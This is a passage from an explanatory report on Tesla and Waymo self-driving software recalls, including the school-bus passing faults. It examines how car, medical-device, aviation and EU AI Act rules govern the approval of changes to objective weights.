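If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function and decided to disable it the day after the second meeting. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or complaints from the function's 15 months in use.

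The function's speed limit of 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) gives Musk's view some support. At that speed, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in less than half a metre once the brakes act. But two of the conditions depended on what the software had detected and which of those objects it treated as relevant. A full stop gives some protection to a pedestrian the software has missed, because the car has more time to detect her and she has more time to see what the car is doing. The absence of reported crashes is weak evidence for his view, because the function worked only at very quiet junctions, where a crash was already unlikely.

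The software did what Tesla designed it to do. A regression test would have passed, because the test's expected result would have been a rolling stop. Catching the problem required someone to question the aim, and it isn't clear whether anyone at Tesla did so before the release. Tesla's report does not describe how the company approved the function, so it cannot be called unreviewed on that basis. The list of conditions resembles the control rules at Uber and Boeing more than it resembles a weighted sum, although Tesla may have combined the two.

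Tesla recalled the test version of FSD again in 2023. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, the company acknowledged that in rare circumstances some manoeuvres, such as moving out of a turn-only lane to continue straight, could break local traffic laws or customs.

### Driving styles as a setting

In October 2025 Tesla added a driving profile called "Mad Max". According to the release note, reproduced in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* (2025), it drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing "Hurry" profile. Some drivers soon wrote on social media that cars using "Mad Max" could exceed the speed limit.

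NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and said that the human driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic law. That month it had also opened a wider investigation of FSD in 2.9 million cars, based on 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Those figures concern FSD in general and do not show whether the new Mad Max profile adds to the risk. NHTSA does not seem to have published a finding about it.

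Tesla has not explained how its profiles work internally. They may resemble the experimental policies of Rowe and Distelzweig and their colleagues, which take a set of weights as an input. Whatever the mechanism, each profile can change the car's choices in situations that the other profiles handle well, so a reviewer has to test all of them. Testing only the most aggressive one would not be enough, because Distelzweig and colleagues' policy collided slightly more often on its cautious setting than on its normal one.

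In its answer about responsibility, NHTSA also assumes there is a driver. On 9 October 2026 the agency began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three video links, and NHTSA listed no crashes or injuries. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that the petition covers 1,000 vehicles. The evaluation commits the agency only to deciding whether to grant the request for an investigation.

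### A pole in a Phoenix alley

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt, and the car suffered some damage. Waymo recalled all 672 of its driverless cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), it explained that such a collision could happen only if four things were true at once:

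1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
2. The perception system, which identifies objects from the sensor data, gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

Waymo did not define the damage score or describe how the planner uses it. The name suggests that it estimates how much harm hitting an object would cause. A planner needs such an estimate because a car that treated every object as solid would swerve or brake for plastic bags.

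Suppose a planner adds a penalty of 100 times the damage score to any path that touches an object. Driving straight to the kerb incurs no other penalty, and steering around the object incurs a penalty of 8 for the extra distance and time. These figures are invented.

| Object in the way | Damage score | Cost of driving into it | Cost of steering round it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | 0.01 | 1 | 8 | drives over the bag |
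| Pole with an accurate score | 0.90 | 90 | 8 | steers round the pole |
| Pole with a score that is too low | 0.05 | 5 | 8 | hits the pole |

The planner's arithmetic is correct in every row, but the car hits the pole because the pole's score of 0.05 is too low. Correcting that score would be better than raising the weight from 100 to 200. The higher weight would raise the penalty for hitting the pole to 10, so the car would avoid it, but the car would also steer around a heap of leaves with the same score, which it used to drive over. In a narrow street, that might take it closer to someone on the other side.

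The first and fourth conditions help explain why the fault could go unnoticed. On most streets, a mapped road edge or a neighbouring object would have kept the car away from the pole even if the pole's damage score was too low, so tests there would have shown cars avoiding poles.

Multiplying the frequencies of the four conditions would also underestimate how often they coincide, because they are not independent. If each held in one pullover out of 50, multiplying would give about one pullover in six million for all four. An alley may well have poles, no kerb and little else for the car to react to, so one visit to such an alley can meet all four conditions.

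The day after the crash, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began to oversee the analysis and two remedies: new software that responded better to poles, and a map with the missing road edges added. On 5 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided that the fault required a report to NHTSA. All of the cars had both remedies by 6 June.

Waymo therefore had a formal process for dealing with faults found on the road. Its report does not describe the software's pre-release checks or identify a release that introduced the fault. The recalled system's production dates go back to March 2022, which suggests a long-standing gap rather than a recent edit. NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) records another Waymo recall, filed in May 2025 and covering 1,212 vehicles.

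### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo's early cars were known for politeness, and always let a human driver go first when both reached an all-way stop at the same time. Waymo deliberately changed this in 2025. Katherine Bindley, who reported on the change for the Wall Street Journal, described it in an NPR interview, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*. The company told her it had made the cars "confidently assertive", and a senior director of product management said that overly passive cars can disrupt traffic.

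That is a reasonable concern, since other drivers had often run into the back of Uber's test cars. But people had seen the newer Waymo cars change lanes without signalling, and police in San Bruno, California, stopped one after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Waymo said it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road and had not set out to make them bend any.

These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have published a count of such violations before and after the change. A car can also make an illegal U-turn because it missed a sign rather than because it was driving more assertively.

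Waymo explained what the change was meant to do but not how it was made, and quite different edits could have produced the same behaviour at a junction. Suppose a planner calculates the expected penalty for going first by multiplying the probability that the other car also sets off by the penalty for the resulting conflict. The planner goes first if this expected penalty is lower than the penalty for waiting.

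| Change | Cost of going first | Cost of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% × 50 = 5 | 4 | waits |
| Raise the cost of waiting | 10% × 50 = 5 | 6 | goes |
| Lower the cost of a conflict | 10% × 35 = 3.5 | 4 | goes |
| Predict other drivers differently | 7% × 50 = 3.5 | 4 | goes |

The three edits have the same result at this junction but would have different effects elsewhere. Raising the penalty for waiting also makes the car wait less behind a parked van. Lowering the penalty for a conflict affects every situation where the planner uses that number, perhaps including encounters with cyclists. The new prediction changes no weights and may be more accurate, in which case the car had been waiting unnecessarily.

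### The school-bus recall

Waymo made a change of the last kind in the summer of 2025, and some of its cars began to drive past stopped school buses. In many US states, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its side stop sign is out, because children may be crossing. The affected cars slowed or stopped for the bus, then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Before the fault appeared, Waymo's software already had features to stop its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the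 bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way.

An invented example shows how a prediction could have this effect. The penalty for blocking a bus is 50 times the probability that the bus is trying to move, and the penalty for driving past it is 20.

| Software | Predicted chance that the bus is trying to move | Cost of staying | Cost of driving past | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
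| Old prediction method | 10% | 5 | 20 | stays |
| New prediction method | 60% | 30 | 20 | drives past |
| New method, cost of driving past doubled | 60% | 30 | 40 | stays |
| The same software at another bus | 90% | 45 | 40 | drives past |

Neither weight has changed in the second row. The objective had always allowed the car to drive past a stopped school bus if the car seemed to be blocking the bus badly enough, but the old predictions never showed blocking that severe. The fault in this example is partly that the objective was wrong from the start and partly that a later change exposed the error. Waymo has not published its cost functions, and its real software may be built quite differently.

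The August change was arguably an objective edit, because it replaced the source of a number that the objective uses. Engineers who improve a prediction method may not think of their work that way, however. A rule that requires a safety review only when someone changes a weight would not have covered this release.

The last two rows show why raising a penalty may be a poor remedy. Doubling the penalty for driving past corrects the case the engineers know about but leaves the fault in place for stronger predictions. According to Waymo, the new software does not prioritize moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. One way to achieve this is to rule out driving past while the bus is showing these signals, whatever the other penalties are. Waymo did not say whether it did this or changed a weight.

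In its report, Waymo attributes the fault to the prediction method and the older features for priority vehicles, and does not mention the assertiveness programme. The fault and the programme may be connected, since both date from 2025 and both involve a car that tends to avoid holding up traffic, but this is a guess without more evidence.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's monitoring recorded the event, but the company recognised its significance only later. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing school buses and found the cause. The report does not give the day, so it isn't clear whether they found it before 17 October, when NHTSA opened an investigation in response to media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

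On 30 October the Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction before the next regular update. After validating it, Waymo installed it on the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Tesla had needed about two days in 2021, but its fault made cars brake sharply with their owners inside, whereas an empty taxi that leaves a bus stop too early has no driver to report the problem.

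Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and said that no collisions had resulted. The recall covered 3,067 cars, so over those 51 days there was about one citation for every 13,000 days of a car's operation, or one every 35 years for a single car. The behaviour occurred more often than that, since a citation requires a camera or a police officer, but an engineer would still learn little from watching a few cars drive around. A test with a stopped school bus would have been far more efficient, provided that it included the kind of scene in which the new method predicted that the bus was trying to move.

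The documents do not show whether Waymo ran such a test before the August release. The committee and the board appear in the report only after cars had begun to pass buses. A careful review may have missed the fault, so the public evidence does not justify calling the release unreviewed.

### More incidents after the remedy

The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses that autumn. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was still crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving or leaving. On 24 November Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it would comply, whether it had corrected the software and whether it planned a recall. The Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later, after considering how often human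 drivers pass school buses illegally.

Waymo refused to suspend its service, saying that the new software handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district replied that five of the incidents had occurred in November, after Waymo reported making the changes. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, since Waymo was installing it until 17 November. That delay cannot explain another incident, which the district reported on 1 December (Republic World, 2025). On 3 December NHTSA sent Waymo a formal list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

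A later incident had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall report. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who can advise the cars from a distance. The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

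The NTSB's March 2026 account is preliminary, as the incident was still under investigation. As described, the car stopped correctly and then drove on because it acted on a wrong answer, not because it gave too much weight to keeping out of the way. Any rule that keeps a car stopped for a school bus with active signals has this weakness, because it works only while the system registers the bus and its signals as present. A cautious design might require a second confirmation before a "No" could release the car, or keep the car waiting until the stop arms had folded back. Either would hold up traffic whenever the car had mistaken another vehicle for a school bus.

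Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo did. This supports Waymo's argument that people often break the rule too, but it does not mean the remedy was adequate. Two days later the district reported another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to investigate whether the remedy for school bus violations had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents under review occurred after Waymo said it had updated every car. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency wants to identify what caused the later incidents. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since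 March 2026.

Both statements can be true, since cars kept passing school buses after the recall but may have done so much less often in the spring. The fact that most incidents came after the remedy is also less damning than it seems, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and almost a year has passed since the remedy. Even if the update had cut the rate by three quarters, more incidents could have occurred after it than before. Still, the Austin incident in January shows that correcting one cause can leave others in place.

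### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's 2026 recalls included other faults in how a car responds to a detected hazard or which hazard it puts first. In May, the company reported that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as a response to water the car had detected, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem.

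In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA, because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that a car might fail to recognise the zone or might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. For example, it might move into a coned-off lane to get away from a lorry drifting towards it. Avoiding the lorry and staying out of the construction zone are both sensible aims, and a developer can test each separately and find that it works, but the car can still choose badly when they conflict.

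This time, Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving without waiting for a software remedy, while engineers looked for the causes. According to another version of the report from NHTSA (2026), the Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after another series of incidents in active construction zones, and the company then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving in them. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from this and was still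 working on a remedy. It is unclear whether the June update had failed or the new incidents had another cause.

The other recall concerned junctions where police officers or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. As with the school buses, the car stopped but did not stay stopped. Waymo finished installing the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

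*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, which was Waymo's whole driverless fleet. This is nearly seven times the 672 cars in the 2024 pole recall, so a fault in one release now affects far more streets at once. A correction also reaches every car, which is an advantage over changing the habits of thousands of human drivers.

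### Waymo's injury record

Waymo says its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers do. When its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, announced the school-bus recall, he said injury crashes involving pedestrians were 12 times less frequent, a reduction of about 92%. These are the company's own figures, and such comparisons depend on finding data on human driving on similar roads. If the figures are even roughly right, replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers because of the recalls would probably lead to more injuries.

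The figures are much less useful for judging a particular software change. They combine many kinds of driving, and they include an illegal pass of a school bus only if the car hits someone. A release could make the cars more dangerous around school buses while the overall injury rate continued to fall.

A single injury is also hard to interpret. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. A careful human driver might also have hit the child, or might have slowed down earlier on seeing other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars as school was starting. Nothing published so far connects the collision to the assertiveness programme or any other edit.

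Reports of violations have the opposite weakness, because they seldom include how often the cars behaved correctly. Nineteen illegal passes in Austin could be a high or a low rate, depending on how many stopped school buses the cars met. The most useful figure would be the number of illegal passes per stopped bus, for each software release and for human drivers on the same roads. Waymo's Safety Board considered rates for human drivers before it decided on the school-bus recall, but the company did not include them in its report to NHTSA.

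## Legal and technical rules for approving changes, 2021–2026

Safety-critical industries have long used change control, a procedure in which engineers record a proposed change, work out what it may affect, decide whether to allow it and test the result before use. The car, medical device and aircraft industries each have their own version, and the European Union is introducing one for AI systems. None of these procedures includes a full review of every change, because companies make too many. The company that wants a change almost always makes the first decision about whether it is minor.

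### One edit, step by step

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, contains a detailed version of the procedure. Suppose the developer whose car kept waiting behind parked vans wants to cut w, the weight on driving close to things, from 60 to 55. Under a procedure of this kind:

1. She files a change request that identifies the software version, the exact change and the reason for it.
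2. Engineers carry out an impact analysis. They list the functions that use w, the hazards those functions could cause, and the tests and documents that rely on the old value.
3. People responsible for the project, its safety and its quality accept, reject or postpone the request.
4. She makes the change, and the team repeats the tests that the impact analysis picked out.
5. The team records the results and the new version.

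The outcome depends mostly on the second step. If the engineer searches the code, they will find that w applies to every object near the car, add cyclists to the list, and discover in a replay that the car now passes a cyclist it used to wait behind. If the engineer instead works from the reason for the request, they may list only "parked vehicles" under affected functions. The managers then approve a change to how the car treats parked vehicles, the tests for that succeed, and the records are complete. A regression test, which repeats earlier tests, would catch the mistake only if an earlier test included a cyclist in that position.

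Changes to reward weights can also bypass the approval procedure. Companies often keep the weights in a separate file so that engineers can tune them without rebuilding the software, and a rule about code changes may not cover that file. ISO 26262 formally covers these values as calibration data, and companies that follow the standard have to specify and verify them as they do the program.

### What the car standards add

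ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, in which electronics or software fail to behave as specified. A car that passes a cyclist at w = 55 is behaving as specified, because it calculates both costs correctly and picks the lower one. Reviewers who limit an impact analysis to malfunctions could therefore correctly conclude that the edit introduces none. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but whose design or sensors are inadequate for the situation. Edits to a system's objective usually fall under this second standard.

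UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists topics the argument must cover, but it sets no driving test and leaves the company to supply the evidence. Suppose the safety case claims that the car leaves enough room when it passes a cyclist, and supports this with simulations run with w at 60. Cutting w to 55 makes that evidence out of date, even if the claim is still true, so the company has to rerun the simulations or explain why the old ones still count. UL 4600 also calls for measurements in service that show whether the claims hold, such as how often cars pass cyclists with less than a given gap. These measurements could reveal an effect the impact analysis missed, but only after release.

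ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two ISO standards to machine-learned components. It matters most for edits to a training reward, where the evidence has to come from testing the newly trained network.

These standards are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them. Outsiders seldom see the impact analyses that companies write under the standards, so they can't easily tell how often an analysis covers only parked vehicles.

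### Type approval and UN Regulation 156

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. This worked well enough when cars didn't change after leaving the factory. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in force since 22 January 2021, adapted the system to cars whose software changes after sale. The regulation comes from UNECE, the United Nations body that hosts the international forum for vehicle rules.

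A manufacturer now needs a certificate for its software update management system, which is its procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. The certificate lasts at most three years unless the authority extends it, according to slides by Intecs Solutions (2021), an Italian engineering company. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the United Kingdom's approval authority, describes the regulation in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* as audit-based and very different from conventional ones. The manufacturer does most of the sorting of updates itself, and the authority checks how it does this.

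According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer assesses whether the existing approval still holds or needs an extension for every update, including those a workshop installs by cable. An identification number, readable from the car, records which approved software the car is running. The certification company UL gives the example of a number for steering software, which has its own UN regulation.

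Cutting w from 60 to 55 changes the commands the planner sends to the steering software, but not the steering software itself. The manufacturer can reasonably conclude that its approvals still hold, unless a regulation that applies to the car limits how close it may drive to a cyclist. Regulation 156 also requires the manufacturer to record whether an update affects other systems needed for safe operation or alters what the vehicle does. The manufacturer should therefore have a written assessment of the edit, but it can release the software before anyone outside the company sees that assessment, which an auditor might read months later among hundreds of others.

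Some authorities do not fully trust one another's audits. At a UN working party, several delegations opposed automatic mutual recognition of management system certificates, according to a session report from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UNECE forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules consist of two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 for countries that use type approval and a Global Technical Regulation for a wider group that includes the United States. Regulation 185 was not yet in force in autumn 2026, because countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation.

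Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. The session reports appear in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). This approach suits edits to a reward function better than Regulation 156 does. A safety case for a driverless car has to cover how the car behaves around cyclists, so a new value of w is directly relevant to it, whereas a list of approved components may not include w.

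It is still unclear how much evidence an authority will expect for a change to one weight. A separate document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements in the same way. It was a draft in mid-2026, with more restructuring planned for September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Self-certification in the United States

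American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves a model before sale. No federal safety standard limits how close an automated car may drive to a cyclist. A company can cut w to 55 and install the change on its whole fleet the same day without telling NHTSA. If the company later decides that the edit created a safety defect, it must report the defect within five working days, and a recall follows, as with the Tesla and Waymo software faults.

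The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* discusses what the Global Technical Regulation could mean for the United States. The American delegation took part in the work and welcomed the result, but the underlying agreement does not require countries to adopt the regulation as national law. Until NHTSA writes its own rule, a federal review of a reward-function weight normally begins after signs of a problem.

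### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises many medical devices before sale, including software that uses machine learning. A manufacturer must apply again before changing an authorised device if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it alters the intended use in a major way. For the highest-risk devices, any change that affects safety or effectiveness normally needs approval. The manufacturer first judges whether a change must go to the FDA, and keeps its own record of changes that don't.

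In December 2022 Congress added another route, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application for the device, and FDA authorises the plan together with the device. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and replaced a December 2024 version with the same three-part structure. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers when a modification still needs a new submission.

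In an invented case comparable to the driving weight, software uses a learned model of the patient to recommend insulin doses. Its cost function gives a weight of 60 to avoiding dangerously low blood sugar. The manufacturer expects it may want to cut this weight to 55, because cautious doses leave some patients' blood sugar too high.

| Part of the plan | What it has to contain | Possible entry for the weight |
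|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test | The weight may move between 50 and 60, in the same way on all devices |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining methods, tests with pass marks set in advance, and the procedure for updating devices | Replay the doses on records from patients whose data played no part in the tuning; time spent with low blood sugar may rise by no more than a set margin |
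| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests deal with the risks | Fewer hours of high blood sugar, against a risk of more low blood sugar, above all during sleep |

If the new weight passes, the manufacturer can install it without a new application. If it fails, the manufacturer has to record the failure and leave the change out. However, FDA's December 2024 text allows the manufacturer to test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. That is sensible when a server crashed during the test, but it lets the manufacturer decide why its own test failed.

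To catch gradual decline, the testing protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Suppose a patient monitor detects 95% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of 2 percentage points. Five updates that each lose 1 point would all pass a comparison with the previous version and lower the rate to 90%. A comparison with the original would stop the third update, which lowers the rate to 92%.

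FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices. One is a monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer may retrain it to give fewer false alarms, provided it still detects nearly as many emergencies. In one scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can advertise this ability. In another scenario, a manufacturer makes exactly the change it planned to its ventilator software, but needs a new authorisation because it judged the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

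The guidance only makes recommendations, but the law behind it is binding. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which FDA can ask a court to seize. Changing the plan usually requires a new authorisation, so a company cannot simply widen the range from 50–60 to 40–60 to accommodate an unfavourable test result. Draft FDA guidance would extend such plans to medical devices in general.

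### Aircraft after the 737 MAX

American aviation rules divide design changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and every other change is major. Manufacturers can approve minor changes by a method the FAA has accepted, before sending the agency any data.

The enlargement of MCAS, the software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down, exposed a weakness in how information reached the FAA under this system of approval, because the agency had worked from an outdated limit. In response, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers of large aircraft must now give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that, like MCAS, changes the flight path without a command from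 the pilots, and must pass on what they learn later. The Act limits the FAA's ability to delegate work on critical design features before it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. It also gives the agency a say in which company employees act on its behalf and forbids managers to interfere with them. In 2024 the FAA made safety management systems compulsory for aircraft manufacturers.

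Suppose a manufacturer wants to cut a weight in an automatic flight-control function from 60 to 55. The manufacturer still begins by classifying the change as minor or major. But the FAA should already have a description of the function, which its engineers can check the change against, and a major change would need a revised safety assessment that covers failures and pilots' responses. The Act makes it harder for a company to conceal such a function, but it keeps the category of minor changes, which an engineer can still use if they sincerely believe that five points make no appreciable difference.

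### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act hardly applies to the reward weight in the driving system. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not cover cars and aircraft directly, because those products have their own approval laws. The European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act does apply directly to other systems that use weights, such as software that ranks job applicants.

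Under the EU AI Act, a provider must assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements (a conformity assessment) before putting it on the market. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A customer who makes such a change can become the system's legal provider and take on the provider's duties.

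*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels research centre CERRE, applies this definition to a retailer that bought a system for ranking job applicants. The retailer's personnel department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings that the vendor supplied for the purpose. No code or training data has changed, but the system's risks may have, since the new weights might exclude more older applicants, for example. CERRE considers this a grey area that official guidance should settle. Article 96 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which CERRE still described as forthcoming in June 2026.

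The wording leaves room for dispute because the definition refers to a change by which compliance "is affected", whereas the European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to one that "may affect" compliance. A personnel manager who has run no tests could say that compliance is not affected as far as anyone knows, but could hardly rule out that it may be. The recital also exempts changes to systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider fixed the changes in advance and assessed them. Since the definition covers only changes that nobody foresaw or planned, a provider could also exempt changes to hand-set weights by assessing the system across a stated range of values at the start. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broad to make the first assessment.

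CERRE's hospital example shows how an approved change to one system can make another perform worse. One system estimates how risky an operation will be for a patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores on a scale that nobody tested it with, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Waymo's new prediction method may have had a similar effect on the part of its software that decided when to move out of a bus's way.

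For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider carries out any new assessment itself, though a national authority may examine it later. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

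### Who decides that a change is minor

The table compares what each set of rules would require for cutting a weight from 60 to 55. The first four rows concern the driving weight, and the others concern a comparable weight in a medical device, an aircraft or a recruitment system.

| Rules | Does the cut need approval from outside? | Who judges first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 and UL 4600 | No | The company | Impact analysis, repeated tests, updated safety case |
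| UN Regulation 156 | Only if it affects an existing approval | The manufacturer | A written assessment, plus tests if the approval needs extending |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Unclear until authorities have applied it | The manufacturer | Updated safety case and reports from service |
| US federal road-vehicle law | No | The manufacturer | None in advance; a defect report if a safety fault emerges |
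| FDA, without a plan | If it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer | A new application, or an internal record |
| FDA, with a plan that covers the cut | No, if it passes the agreed tests | FDA, when it authorised the plan | Results against pass marks set in advance |
| FAA | If the change is major | The manufacturer | Revised safety assessment |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Usually not, even if the change is substantial | Whoever makes the change | A new conformity assessment if the change is substantial |

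In seven of the eight rows, the company is the first to decide whether its own change matters. There are good reasons for this, since the company knows its software best and an agency that had to sort every edit would do little else. Honest misjudgment is a greater danger than dishonesty. The developer in the van example had good reason to call the cut to 55 minor, and she could have learned otherwise only by running the tests that a full review would have required.

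A rule can rely less on this judgement if it depends on the kind of parameter being changed, regardless of the size of the change. For instance, any edit to a weight that affects how close the car drives to people could require the same fixed set of replays, whether the weight changes by half a point or by thirty. CERRE suggests a similar approach for the AI Act, with lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial. It also suggests reassessing systems periodically, in case a series of small updates has added up to a substantial one, but warns that this would make compliance more burdensome.

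### The argument over delay

The most serious objection to stricter approval is that it would slow safety fixes. FDA aims to decide on the most common type of device application within 90 days of its own working time. Waymo's cars received 12 citations in 51 days for responding incorrectly to school buses. At that rate, they would have received about 21 more if Waymo had needed to wait 90 days to correct the fault. An approval rule would also have delayed the release that introduced the fault. Whether the rule would have made children safer overall depends on how often reviewers would have found such a fault, which nobody has measured.

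Slow approval also encourages companies to save up their edits and submit them together. If ten edits go out at once and the cars start to pass cyclists too closely, the cause could be any one of the edits or an interaction between any of the 45 pairs, whereas engineers would suspect the latest edit if they had gone out one at a time. One edit can also hide another's effect in the test results, for example when a lower weight brings the car closer to cyclists while a new speed limit reduces the number of hard stops.

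Heavier scrutiny of major changes gives companies a reason to describe their changes as minor, much as Boeing's staff chose to present MCAS as an addition to an older system.

Carmakers face an additional delay that has little to do with safety. After finishing a correction and satisfying the approval authority, a manufacturer may still have to deal with registration rules that differ between countries. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, asked governments to harmonise their laws so that updates relevant to a vehicle's approval could reach cars already on the road. CERRE objects more broadly that if the Commission reads "substantial modification" too widely, providers may leave known weaknesses alone to avoid more compliance work. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series in which CERRE published this. They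 have an interest in the answer, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the paper.

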